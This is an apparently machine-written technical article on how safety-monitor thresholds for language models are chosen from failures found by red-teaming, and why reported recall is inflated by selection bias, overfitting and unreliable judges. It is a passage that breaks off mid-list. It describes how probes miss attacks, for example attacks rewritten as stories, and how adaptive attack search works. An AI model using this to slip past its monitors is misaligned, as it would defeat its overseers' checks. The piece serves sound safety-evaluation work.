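# Selection bias when safety thresholds are fitted to failures found by adversarial search

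## Safety thresholds and failures found by search

Companies that run large language models usually add safeguards against dangerous requests and dangerous behaviour. Many of these safeguards use a monitor that scores how suspicious each input, output or conversation is, and they act when the score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, developers need examples of the behaviour the safeguard should catch. Such examples are rare in everyday use, so developers attack their own systems, by hand or with automated tools, and keep the cases in which the systems fail. A threshold tuned and tested on these failures can look better than it is, because the method of attack influences which failures turn up and developers often use the same failures both to choose the threshold and to evaluate it.

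### Scores, probes and thresholds

Scores come from several kinds of monitor. A developer can prompt a second language model to read each conversation and rate it. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a probe takes the activations at one middle layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), combines them into a single score and compares the score with a threshold, written τ:

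flag the input if score > τ; otherwise let it pass.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra cost is running the small classifier. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the running cost.

An alarm threshold cannot make up for a poor score, and it can fail even when the score ranks cases well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a comparison of statistical methods for raising alarms while a model is running, found a single calibrated threshold simple and effective, though the monitor is only as good as its signal. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter instructions planted by an attacker. A randomly chosen unsafe attempt outscored a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold set to keep false alarms to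 5%, the probe caught no unsafe attempt in any of the 38 cases that contained one. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the minimum set in advance was 40 such cases, but the result is still a reason not to infer alarm quality from a ranking statistic.

### What a threshold triggers

Crossing a threshold usually triggers an alarm. The safeguard may flag the case for later review, block the response, or escalate to a human or a more expensive monitor. Some systems use two thresholds. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, inputs below the lower threshold pass, inputs above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest.

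Alarms also need a unit of counting, which might be a single message, a conversation or a whole task, and one task may contain many scored steps. Gao calculates that if a harmless task offers ten independent chances for a false alarm, each with a probability of 5%, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who counts steps and an operator who counts tasks would then report false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of about eight for the same threshold.

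Crossing a threshold can instead trigger a direct change to the model's activations, without raising an alarm. Activation capping, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), reduces the activations' component along a chosen direction to τ whenever it exceeds τ, and the model continues its computation from the changed activations. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or blocks a legitimate user, whereas a mistaken intervention may alter a harmless answer without anyone noticing.

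### False positive rate and recall

A threshold's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard flags. Its recall, or true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the safeguard flags.

In an example with ten cases, five are harmless, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. The other five are real failures, with scores of 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The safeguard flags every case that scores above the threshold.

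| Threshold | Harmless cases flagged | False positive rate | Failures flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so catching more failures generally means bothering more innocent users. Doctors face the same trade-off when they choose a cutoff for a diagnostic test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the example of a blood-based measure for deciding who should have a prostate biopsy. Lowering its cutoff from 0.08 to 0.05 raised recall from 98% to 99.6% and the false positive rate from 84% to 97%.

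Recall is an average over the failures chosen for the test. If all five failures above had resembled the one that scored 0.35, the same monitor would have had zero recall at a threshold of 0.50.

### The cycle of searching and fitting

Developers commonly arrive at a threshold, and revise it, by going round four steps.

1. Search. People or programs look for inputs on which the system fails, often steering by what worked earlier. This is adversarial search; when people do it, the usual name is red-teaming. One run with a stated method, target and budget is a campaign, and the failures it returns are the found failures.
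2. Group. Developers sort the found failures into failure modes, groups that share a cause.
3. Set the threshold. They score the found failures and a sample of harmless cases, choose a threshold that gives an acceptable balance, and report its false positive rate and recall.
4. Search again, now against the system with the new safeguard in place. Whatever gets through joins the collection, and the developers regroup and refit.

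Errors enter before anyone fits a threshold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, points out that without a written specification of attack categories and the number of cases each needs, nobody can say what fraction of the possible attacks a campaign covered. The label "failure" is also uncertain, because a judge, often another language model, decides which attacks succeeded. The chapter calculates the judge's reported success rate as its true positive rate times the share of attacks that really succeed, plus its false positive rate times the share of attacks that don't. Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed and the judge recognises 90% of those, but also mislabels 5% of the unsuccessful ones. It will report a success rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the "failures" it reports will be mislabelled. The rest of the analysis assumes correct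 labels, which in practice someone has to check.

### Three populations of cases

Ordinary traffic is what users send from day to day. Nearly all of it is harmless, and the false positive rate should be measured on it. Found failures are those the search campaigns returned. Failures in use are those that will occur once the system is running, whether through real attackers or by accident. Recall should be measured on failures in use, but nobody has a list of them when choosing the threshold, so found failures stand in for them.

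The effect of the substitution depends on the search. At one fixed threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of harmless short coding prompts, a set that includes real user traffic. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts that security experts had curated. Applying known jailbreaks (ready-made manipulations, such as adding a suffix to the prompt) to the curated attacks lowered the miss rate to 2.41%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote curated attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them.

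So the same probe has a recall of about 98%, 91% or 58% depending on the set of attacks, though the underlying malicious requests came from the same kind of source each time. A developer who had tried only the ready-made jailbreaks would have reported about 98% in good faith. Experts or programs produced all of these attacks, and none of the sets is a random sample of real misuse, so recall after launch could be anywhere between 58% and 98%, or outside that range.

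### Selection bias and overfitting

The recall that a developer reports can differ from the recall in use for two reasons. Fix the threshold at the value the developer chose, and write R(fit) for recall on the very failures that served to choose it, R(search) for recall over all the failures that campaigns of the same kind would return, and R(use) for recall over failures in use. Then

R(fit) − R(use) = [R(fit) − R(search)] + [R(search) − R(use)].

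The first bracket is overfitting, which arises because the developer fitted choices to the quirks of particular cases. The second is selection bias, which arises because the failures found by search differ systematically from those that occur in use. If the three recalls were 95%, 91% and 70%, overfitting would account for 4 percentage points of the gap and selection bias for 21.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) used random sampling to study overfitting without selection bias. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire as a complete population and drew 1,000 samples from it at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people. In every sample they picked the cutoff that looked best and measured its accuracy on the same people. This overestimated recall, though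 by less in larger samples. A similar earlier study of a postnatal depression questionnaire found an average overestimate of 7 percentage points with 100 people and 1 point with 1,000.

Selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Its medical counterpart is spectrum bias, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* illustrates with studies that recruit patients separately from healthy volunteers. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", and a test detects a larger share of them than it would of patients in a clinic. Recruiting ten times as many such patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Similarly, Gao notes that more calibration data can help to certify a threshold for an activation monitor but cannot guarantee that the threshold carries over to deployment.

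Detecting overfitting and detecting selection bias therefore require different fresh data. To check for overfitting, the developer freezes the threshold and measures recall on new failures from the same search, either from a repeat of the campaign or from cases set aside before fitting. A drop larger than chance would explain shows overfitting. If recall holds up, selection bias may still be present, because the new cases came from the same search. To check for selection bias, the developer needs failures found another way. The best source is a random sample of real use, labelled by people who cannot see the monitor's scores. Incidents that came to light only because the monitor flagged them would introduce a new selection effect. A campaign with a different search method is a weaker substitute, because it can show that recall depends on the search but not how far either search is from real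 use.

Image recognition provides some evidence on which error is larger. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on newly collected images and found lower accuracy than on the original test images. It attributes the drop mainly to differences between the old and new images, even though researchers had tuned against the original images for about a decade. If overfitting from that tuning had caused the drop, the later classifiers, which had been tuned the most, should have lost most of their advantage on the new images, but their advantage grew. The same may not hold for a safeguard, because the image benchmarks had large test sets, and a threshold fitted to a few dozen failures is more affected by chance.

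Using the same data to choose an analysis and to judge it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces statisticians' concern about it back to the 1940s. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used all their brain-scan data to pick promising locations, and only then split the data into halves for training and testing a decoder. On pure random noise, the decoder appeared to be more than 90% accurate, although chance was 50%. When they picked the locations on independent data, its accuracy on the noise fell to chance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends fixing the analysis in advance or choosing it on different data from the data used to test it. For a safety threshold, this removes the overfitting but not the selection bias. Kriegeskorte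 and colleagues use "selection bias" more broadly, as another way of looking at circularity.

### An invented example

These errors can be measured in an invented example, where the true mix of failures is known. A monitor gives each case one score, and each case counts as one unit. The scores of harmless cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Failures come in three modes, A, B and C, whose scores are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1 but have different means. Mode A is the easiest for the monitor to detect, and mode C's scores overlap most with those of harmless cases.

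| | Mean score | Share of failures in use | Share of found failures | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 3 | 50% | 80% | 160 |
| Mode B | 2 | 30% | 18% | 36 |
| Mode C | 1 | 20% | 2% | 4 |

The developer can count how many of the 200 found failures belong to each mode, but does not know each mode's share of failures in use. The example also makes the developer's task easier by assuming that the search distorts only the mix of modes, so found failures of mode C have the same distribution of scores as mode C failures in use. A real search may also distort the distribution of scores within a mode, for instance by returning only the crudest examples.

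## How the search determines which failures are found

A campaign is a way of sampling failures, even if nobody planned it as one. Survey statisticians ask how likely each household was to enter their sample, and the same question shows how found failures come to differ from failures in use. For any input x, write

- t(x) for the expected number of times the campaign tries x,
- f(x) for the probability that the system fails on x in one try,
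- j(x) for the probability that the judge recognises such a failure,
- u(x) for the expected number of times x occurs in use.

On average the campaign collects t(x) × f(x) × j(x) failures on x, while use produces u(x) × f(x). Dividing the one by the other gives

t(x) × j(x) / u(x).

An input is overrepresented in the collection, compared with other inputs, if the search tries it more often than its share of use would justify or if the judge detects its failures more readily. The system's own probability of failing on that input doesn't affect this bias, because it scales the failures found in the search and those that occur in use by the same factor.

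### Seeds, objectives and stopping rules

Most campaigns start from seed prompts, which are requests that the system ought to refuse, and then vary them. Inputs far from every seed have a t(x) close to zero. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual lists hold only 100 to 500 prompts, mostly short single requests in English. Some studies used as few as 40 of these prompts, and many did not properly document how they chose them. Seeds can also be poor examples of the behaviour being tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results from human testers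 also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they complete and which tools the model can use.

The objective determines which failures the search pursues. A search can be designed to find as many failures as possible, the most severe ones, or those that an existing safeguard misses, and these objectives produce very different collections.

The stopping rule also affects which failures a search finds. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studies a search that ends at its first failure, and shows that the fastest such search would repeatedly try the single starting situation most likely to produce one. This is a good way to prove that a system can fail, but it reveals little about how the system usually fails.

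Many campaigns work through a list of requests and move on from each one after the first failure. Suppose the system fails on one request in 50% of tries and on another in 1%, and the campaign allows up to 392 tries per request. It will almost certainly find a failure on the first request, after about two tries on average. It will find one on the second with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, after about 98 tries on average. The collection then holds roughly one failure from each request, although a thousand users making each request once would see about 500 failures on the first and 10 on the second.

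A search that stops at the first failure also tends to miss rarer kinds of failure. If a request produces a blatant failure in 10% of tries and a subtle one in 1%, the first failure is subtle only one time in 11. Continuing for 200 tries would give an 87% chance of finding at least one subtle failure.

### Feedback from earlier hits

An adaptive search runs more of its later tests where earlier ones found failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft Research. A language model called the Challenger writes a test, the target model responds, and another model, the Judge, decides whether the response is a failure. Each test belongs to a risk category, such as hallucination or prompt injection, and there are 12 categories by default. After testing every category once, the program usually picks the next one by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number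 for each category from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where n is the number of tests so far in that category and f is the number of failures, and it tests the category with the highest draw.

Early luck has a large effect under this rule. If there are just two categories, and one has produced three failures in five tests while the other has produced none in five, the second gets the next test only 3% of the time. Yet a category in which the target fails 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of producing no failures in five tests. In a run of 99 tests that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the first 12 produced no failures, and 58 of the other 87 (67%) went to two categories.

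Their main experiments compare this search with static replay, which sends stored prompts to the target unchanged. The targets were seven recent models, and each run had a budget of 1,000 tests for text or 3,200 for agents that use tools. Adaptive search found a higher failure rate for every target that had a baseline. A further experiment used only Kimi K2.6 as the target and paired each of seven models as Challenger with each of the seven as Judge, for a total of 49 runs.

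| Search against Kimi K2.6 | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static replay, seven Judges | 0% | 5.5% |
| Adaptive search, 49 Challenger–Judge pairs | 8.1% | 77.0% |

The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation between the 49 runs, and the choice of Judge accounted for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% is due to particular pairings or to chance, but one run per pairing is not enough to tell these apart.

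With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the failure rates for the same target levelled off at values from 27.7% to 77%, depending on the Judge. None of the seven rates, one for each Judge, moved by more than 1.5 percentage points between test 225 and test 285, so longer campaigns would not have shown which rate was right. Zhang and colleagues take the levelling-off as a sign of stability, which is fair as long as "stable" refers to what one search finds. They say that their rates do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

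### The judge as a filter

A failure enters the collection only if the judge recognises it. In the invented example, suppose that a search tried each failure mode as often as it occurs in use (50% mode A, 30% mode B and 20% mode C), but that the judge recognised 95% of mode A failures, 80% of mode B and 30% of mode C. The collection would then be 61% mode A, 31% mode B and 8% mode C. This is a problem if the monitor and the judge are similar language models, because the judge may leave out of the test the same failures that the monitor would miss.

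Automated judges also count harmless outputs as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods on four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests. The study kept outputs that one automated judge called harmful and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People rated 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts support 22% harmful.) The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

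That last result comes from a sample that leaves out everything the first judge called harmless, including the plain refusals that almost any judge would label correctly, so the other judges would probably do better on a campaign's full output. The study also cannot show how many real failures the first judge missed.

The finding about inflated success rates is more secure, because it concerns only the outputs that a judge called harmful. In one comparison, a method that samples many random variations of a prompt had the highest reported success rate of any attack. It had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of positive verdicts that people confirmed.

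Having more models review the verdicts may not catch errors. Zhang and colleagues had six models review 282 verdicts from one of their runs, and 98.9% of the reviews agreed with the original verdict. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by human standards.

Harmless outputs mislabeled as failures can make a fitted threshold too low. Suppose 80% of a collection is mode A failures and 20% is mislabeled harmless outputs with typical harmless scores. To flag 90% of this collection, the developer has to lower the threshold to about 0, where the safeguard flags half of all harmless cases. With correct labels, a threshold of 1.72 would catch 90% of mode A failures and flag 4% of harmless cases.

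### What to log

A list of 200 failures means little without the attempts that produced it. Failures were easy to find if the campaign made 1,000 attempts, but not if it made a million. In the latter case, the developer can also learn from the areas where the search found few or no failures. The log should therefore contain every attempt, including those that found no failure.

| Step | What to record |
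|---|---|
| Seeds | The full list, the source of each prompt, the reason for choosing it, and the attempts that grew out of it |
| Objective | The exact scoring rule, any changes during the campaign, and the safeguard and threshold in force |
| Feedback | The order of attempts, the earlier results that influenced each one and, where a program chose at random, the probability of its choice |
| Stopping | The budget, the limit on tries per request, and the reason each line of attack ended |
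| Judge | The full output, the verdict, the judge's version and instructions, and human labels for a random sample of both positive and negative verdicts |

Zhang and colleagues' system stores most of this, including a label for whether each test came from a seed or was invented by the Challenger. Such detail is hard to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

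*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first, since any one of them may be false.

### Two directions of bias

In the invented example, 1% of harmless cases score above 2.33. If the developer sets the threshold there, a failure's chance of triggering the safeguard depends on its mode. With Z for a standard normal variable, the chances are

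- mode A: P(Z > 2.33 − 3) = 74.9%,
- mode B: P(Z > 2.33 − 2) = 37.1%,
- mode C: P(Z > 2.33 − 1) = 9.2%.

Overall recall is the average of these, weighted by the mix of modes:

found failures: 0.80 × 74.9% + 0.18 × 37.1% + 0.02 × 9.2% ≈ 67%

failures in use: 0.50 × 74.9% + 0.30 × 37.1% + 0.20 × 9.2% ≈ 50%.

The developer chose the threshold of 2.33 using only harmless cases, so the whole gap, about 16 percentage points before rounding, comes from selection bias and none from overfitting. The selective judge described above would by itself raise the measured recall from 50% to 58%.

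This kind of optimism is likely when a search is scored by the number of failures it finds. Such a search tends to favour crude, familiar requests because they are quick to produce and easy for a judge to recognise, and the monitor's training data often includes many similar requests.

A search that counts only failures that get past the safeguard can make the safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose the safeguard has a threshold of 2.33 and a new campaign with this objective searches only within mode A. The campaign keeps only the 25.1% of mode A failures that score below 2.33. The safeguard's recall on these failures is zero by construction, although it catches 75% of mode A failures and half of all failures in use.

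To catch 90% of the new finds, the developer needs a threshold with 10% of them below it. That is 10% of 25.1%, or 2.5%, of all mode A failures. A normal distribution has 2.5% of its values more than 1.96 standard deviations below its mean, so the new threshold is

3 − 1.96 = 1.04.

At a threshold of 1.04, the safeguard catches 97.5% of all mode A failures, not 90%. It also flags P(Z > 1.04), or 15%, of harmless cases, up from 1%. If the goal was to catch 90% of mode A failures, a threshold of 1.72 would have done so while flagging only 4% of harmless cases.

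The measured recall of 90% is too low for mode A but too high for all failures in use, where recall at a threshold of 1.04 is 83%. The campaign found no failures from modes B and C.

Logging the attempts that the safeguard blocked would have prevented part of this problem. Those attempts are the missing three quarters of mode A. The developer can add them back to the collection if it kept each attempt's score and checks how the model would have responded without the safeguard.

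### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often cite attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, to show that a new safeguard or a lower threshold has made a system safer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare these rates to the survival rate among participants in a clinical trial, which matters as an estimate of survival among future patients. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence) and both measure it accurately (measurement validity).

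Published comparisons can give one attack more attempts than another. One study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%, against the same model. The researchers had sampled 392 answers to each request for their own attack and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but sampled only one answer per request for the rival. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is weak evidence about whether the best method beats plain repetition.

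Judges can break a comparison even if every request gets one try. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail on half of the attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports success rates of 46% and 60%. This happens if it recognises 76% of real successes on one system and 90% on the other, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of the unsuccessful attacks:

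0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

Small technical choices also add noise to measured attack success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model with several defensible settings, such as different prompt templates and numerical precisions, and got rates from 71% to 85%.

A high success rate is not strong evidence by itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a failed attempt should change our estimate of whether a model is unsafe. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one failed attempt makes the odds that the model is unsafe nine times smaller. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, the outcome of an attempt provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

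In a before-and-after test of a threshold, the developer should keep the seeds, number of tries, stopping rule and judge the same. An adaptive search will still take a different path once the safeguard changes, so the result compares the failures one method can find in each version, not how each version handles the same inputs.

### Reweighting the found failures

If the developer knows how likely the search was to try each input, weights can undo the selection. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues gave an early version for learned agents, using a simulated car that should not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that should not fall over. In ordinary operation, starting situations x occur with probability p(x). The search draws them with probability q(x) instead. If Cᵢ is 1 when run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over n runs is

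P̂ = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × Cᵢ.

Suppose 1% of ordinary drives are on ice, and the car crashes on 10% of those drives and 0.1% of the rest. A search that spends half of its 10,000 runs on ice expects 500 crashes there and 5 elsewhere, for a raw crash rate of about 5%. Each crash on ice gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other crash gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted total is 10 + 9.9 = 19.9 crashes in 10,000 runs, or about 0.2%, which is the true rate.

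Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on earlier, weaker versions of each agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose where to search. In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing to find a failure of the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate, which requires covering all the kinds of failure that matter rather than finding one of any kind. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

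The same idea works for recall. Each found failure gets the weight w = u(x) / (t(x) × j(x)), the inverse of the ratio at the start of this section, and the recall estimate is the weight of the flagged failures divided by the total weight. In the invented example, mode A failures get a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, mode B 1.67 and mode C 10, and expected recall at a threshold of 2.33 returns to 50%.

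The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each of the four mode C failures now carries 5% of the total weight, so chance variation in just one of their scores can move the estimate by 5 percentage points. The 200 weighted failures give about as much precision as 71 unweighted ones, as measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw².

Weighting whole groups assumes that the search sampled fairly within each group. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, by Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, examines this assumption for image tests to which researchers have added hard cases. In its example, accuracy is 77% on the original mix of images and 69% on the harder one. Reweighting the difficulty levels recovers performance on the original mix if the added images are a random draw from original images of the same difficulty. If someone built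 or picked them in a special way, the original performance is "not recoverable" without knowing exactly how. The campaign that kept only scores below 2.33 fails the random-draw condition, because no weight on mode A can restore the high-scoring failures it discarded.

Language models are one setting where the search probabilities are known. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. Their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by devoting more of their samples to partial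 answers that look likely to end in failure. Fixing the request makes the problem easier, but an estimate for one request is a poor guide to deployment. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

For most campaigns, nobody can calculate the weights. A human tester cannot state the probability of thinking of a particular prompt, and a Challenger model's next test depends on everything before it. The frequency of each attack in use is just as uncertain. If q(x) is very small for some failures, their weights are very large, and a small sample will usually miss them, so the estimated risk will be too low.

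The formula also requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur in use. Failures that the search could never reach add nothing to the sum, and estimating how many there are requires other methods. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing some test inputs at random from ordinary traffic, with known probabilities. These inputs cover what current users send, but not attacks that nobody has tried yet.

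## Grouping the failures into failure modes

Reweighting by failure mode requires knowing which mode each failure belongs to. The failures in the invented example were already sorted into modes A, B and C, but those from a real campaign are unsorted, so the developer has to work out which ones share a cause.

### The procedure

Grouping usually takes five steps.

1. Remove near-duplicates. A search often returns many versions of one successful prompt, with only a name or a number changed. The developer keeps one version for clustering and records how many others there were and which seed they grew from.
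2. Choose a representation. Each failure becomes a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how far apart two failures are.
3. Cluster. An algorithm puts failures that lie close together into the same group.
4. Describe each group. A person or a language model writes down what its members have in common, precisely enough to exclude similar failures outside the group.
5. Test the descriptions on withheld failures, which the developer set aside before step 2. Someone assigns them to groups using only the descriptions, and then checks whether each failure really has the cause described.

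Jaccard similarity is a simple way to spot near-duplicates. It is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If two prompts each have 24 distinct words and differ in one, they share 23 of 25, a similarity of 0.92. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) used 0.92 as the cutoff when checking that newly generated test tasks did not copy existing ones. A translated prompt would score close to zero against the original, so the developer also needs the record of seeds.

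The way failures are represented determines which ones count as similar. If they are represented by numbers computed from the request text, they tend to be grouped by topic. Two requests about chemistry may end up together even though the model failed because of a role-play in one case and a translation trick in the other. Adding a written explanation of each error helps to separate them, but the quality of the groups then depends on the quality of the explanations.

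Grouping failures by the model's activations doesn't require explaining each failure, and it puts together inputs that the model processes in similar ways. But a probe also uses activations, so the groups may only separate failures with high probe scores from those with low scores. A third option is to record which of several models fail on each input. This avoids judging the text, but every input must be run on every model, and inputs that all the models fail on look the same whatever the cause.

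### Density-based clustering and "noise"

Density-based clustering looks for regions where failures are crowded together. HDBSCAN, a widely used version, first measures how crowded each failure's surroundings are, for instance by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. It then links failures that lie within a certain distance of each other, leaving out those in sparse surroundings, and gradually shortens that distance. Nearly all the failures are connected at first, but as the distance shrinks, they split into smaller groups and isolated failures drop out. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that have at least a minimum number of members and stay connected over a wide range of distances. These groups are the clusters, and HDBSCAN labels all other failures "noise". The developer chooses the minimum size and which neighbour to measure, but not the number of clusters.

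"Noise" means only that a failure has too few close neighbours in this collection. Such a failure may be a labelling mistake, or it may belong to a serious failure mode that the search rarely found. In the invented example, the search found only four failures of mode C. With Saban's minimum cluster size of 10, these four could not form their own cluster, so they would be marked as noise or join a cluster of other failures.

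If the developer deletes these failures as noise, measured recall at a threshold of 2.33 goes from 67% to 68%, so nothing looks wrong. But the deletion removes the only evidence of a mode that makes up 20% of failures in use. It is safer to keep each noise failure as a group of one and have someone read it.

### Three systems compared

*PROBELLM* (Yue Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) searches for questions that a language model answers wrongly and clusters the wrong answers. *ProbeAgent* (Yue Huang, Ma et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that carry out tasks over many steps. Saban's FailureScope clusters test tasks by which models fail on them. All three deal mainly with wrong answers and unfinished work rather than dangerous outputs, but the grouping problem is the same.

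| | ProbeLLM | FailureScope | ProbeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it clusters | Wrong answers from one model | Tasks that at least one of four leading models fails | Errors in agents' failed runs |
| Representation | Text of the question and a description of the error | Passes and failures of 18 models, with a little weight on the text | Text explaining the error, its trigger and its correction |
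| Groups | 10 to 19 for each of four models | 25 from 1,253 tasks | 565 from 1,244 failures |
| Left ungrouped | 31.7% to 50.5% noise | 3.0% noise | 29% in groups of one |
| Main check | People spot a failure from another group 93.3% of the time | AUC of 0.88 for predicting which groups a new model fails | 88.5% agreement on withheld failures |

The quality figures in the last row measure different things, so they do not rank the systems.

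ProbeLLM tests whether its clusters make sense to people. Five annotators saw sets of four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A language model describes each cluster from typical members and failures at the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The pairs help the model avoid claiming too much. Annotators rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, but they compared each description with failures from the cluster that had produced it, so the ratings don't measure whether it fits new failures.

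Huang and colleagues also reran HDBSCAN with different minimum cluster sizes and neighbour settings. Among pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, the average pair did so under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target model. They call this consistently high, but 55% is rather low for a developer who wants to attach a threshold to each cluster, because nearly half the settings separated the average pair or labelled one of the two failures noise.

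FailureScope's main result is that its groups can help predict the failures of a model that wasn't used to build them. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted the groups in which the missing model would fail at least half of the tasks. Copying the most similar model's results gave an AUC of 0.88, meaning that in 88% of pairs, a group the model failed ranked above a group it passed. A majority vote of the other models reached 0.74.

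The clusters do not always capture a nameable cause. In a check on an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled tasks matched their cluster's label. The match rate was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30.0% for the parts of the largest cluster.

Saban also reports a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters barely separate. FailureScope scored 0.119, but a much higher score would not have been better evidence. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, because 12 of the 18 models had no results on three of the six benchmarks. Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. Filling them with zeros, which counts every untested task as a failure, raised the score to 0.774, probably because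 tasks from those three benchmarks then had identical entries for those 12 models and looked like tight clusters.

Grouping can also reveal labelling mistakes. When Saban applied the method to attacks on agents, one group consisted of attacks that a judge had marked as successful in 73% to 100% of runs, although no agent had carried out the harmful step. Researchers should remove such a group from the collection before fitting a threshold to the remaining failures.

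### Testing whether a group has a common cause

ProbeAgent has the most thorough checks of the three. For each failed run, a language model writes what the agent did wrong, at what stage, under what condition (the trigger), and what would have corrected it. A program turns these explanations into numbers, compares them in pairs, and links the very similar pairs. A model judges many of the doubtful ones.

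Linking failures in pairs can put unrelated failures in the same group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even if A and C have nothing in common. ProbeAgent therefore requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the highest similarity between a member and an outsider by a set margin, and it splits groups that don't meet this requirement. In a test on 961 failures, this produced 505 groups. Without the requirement there were 23, one of which held 650 failures, and agreement on withheld failures fell from 91.8% to 78.0%.

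To measure that agreement, Huang and colleagues set aside every fourth failure before grouping. A model assigned each of these to the description that fitted it, if any did, and then judged whether it had the same cause as the first member of the chosen group. On the full collection, the answer was yes for 88.5% of the assigned failures. Three features make this figure hard to interpret:

- It leaves out withheld failures that matched no description, so it cannot show how much of the collection the descriptions cover.
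- The same model assigned the failures and checked the assignments.
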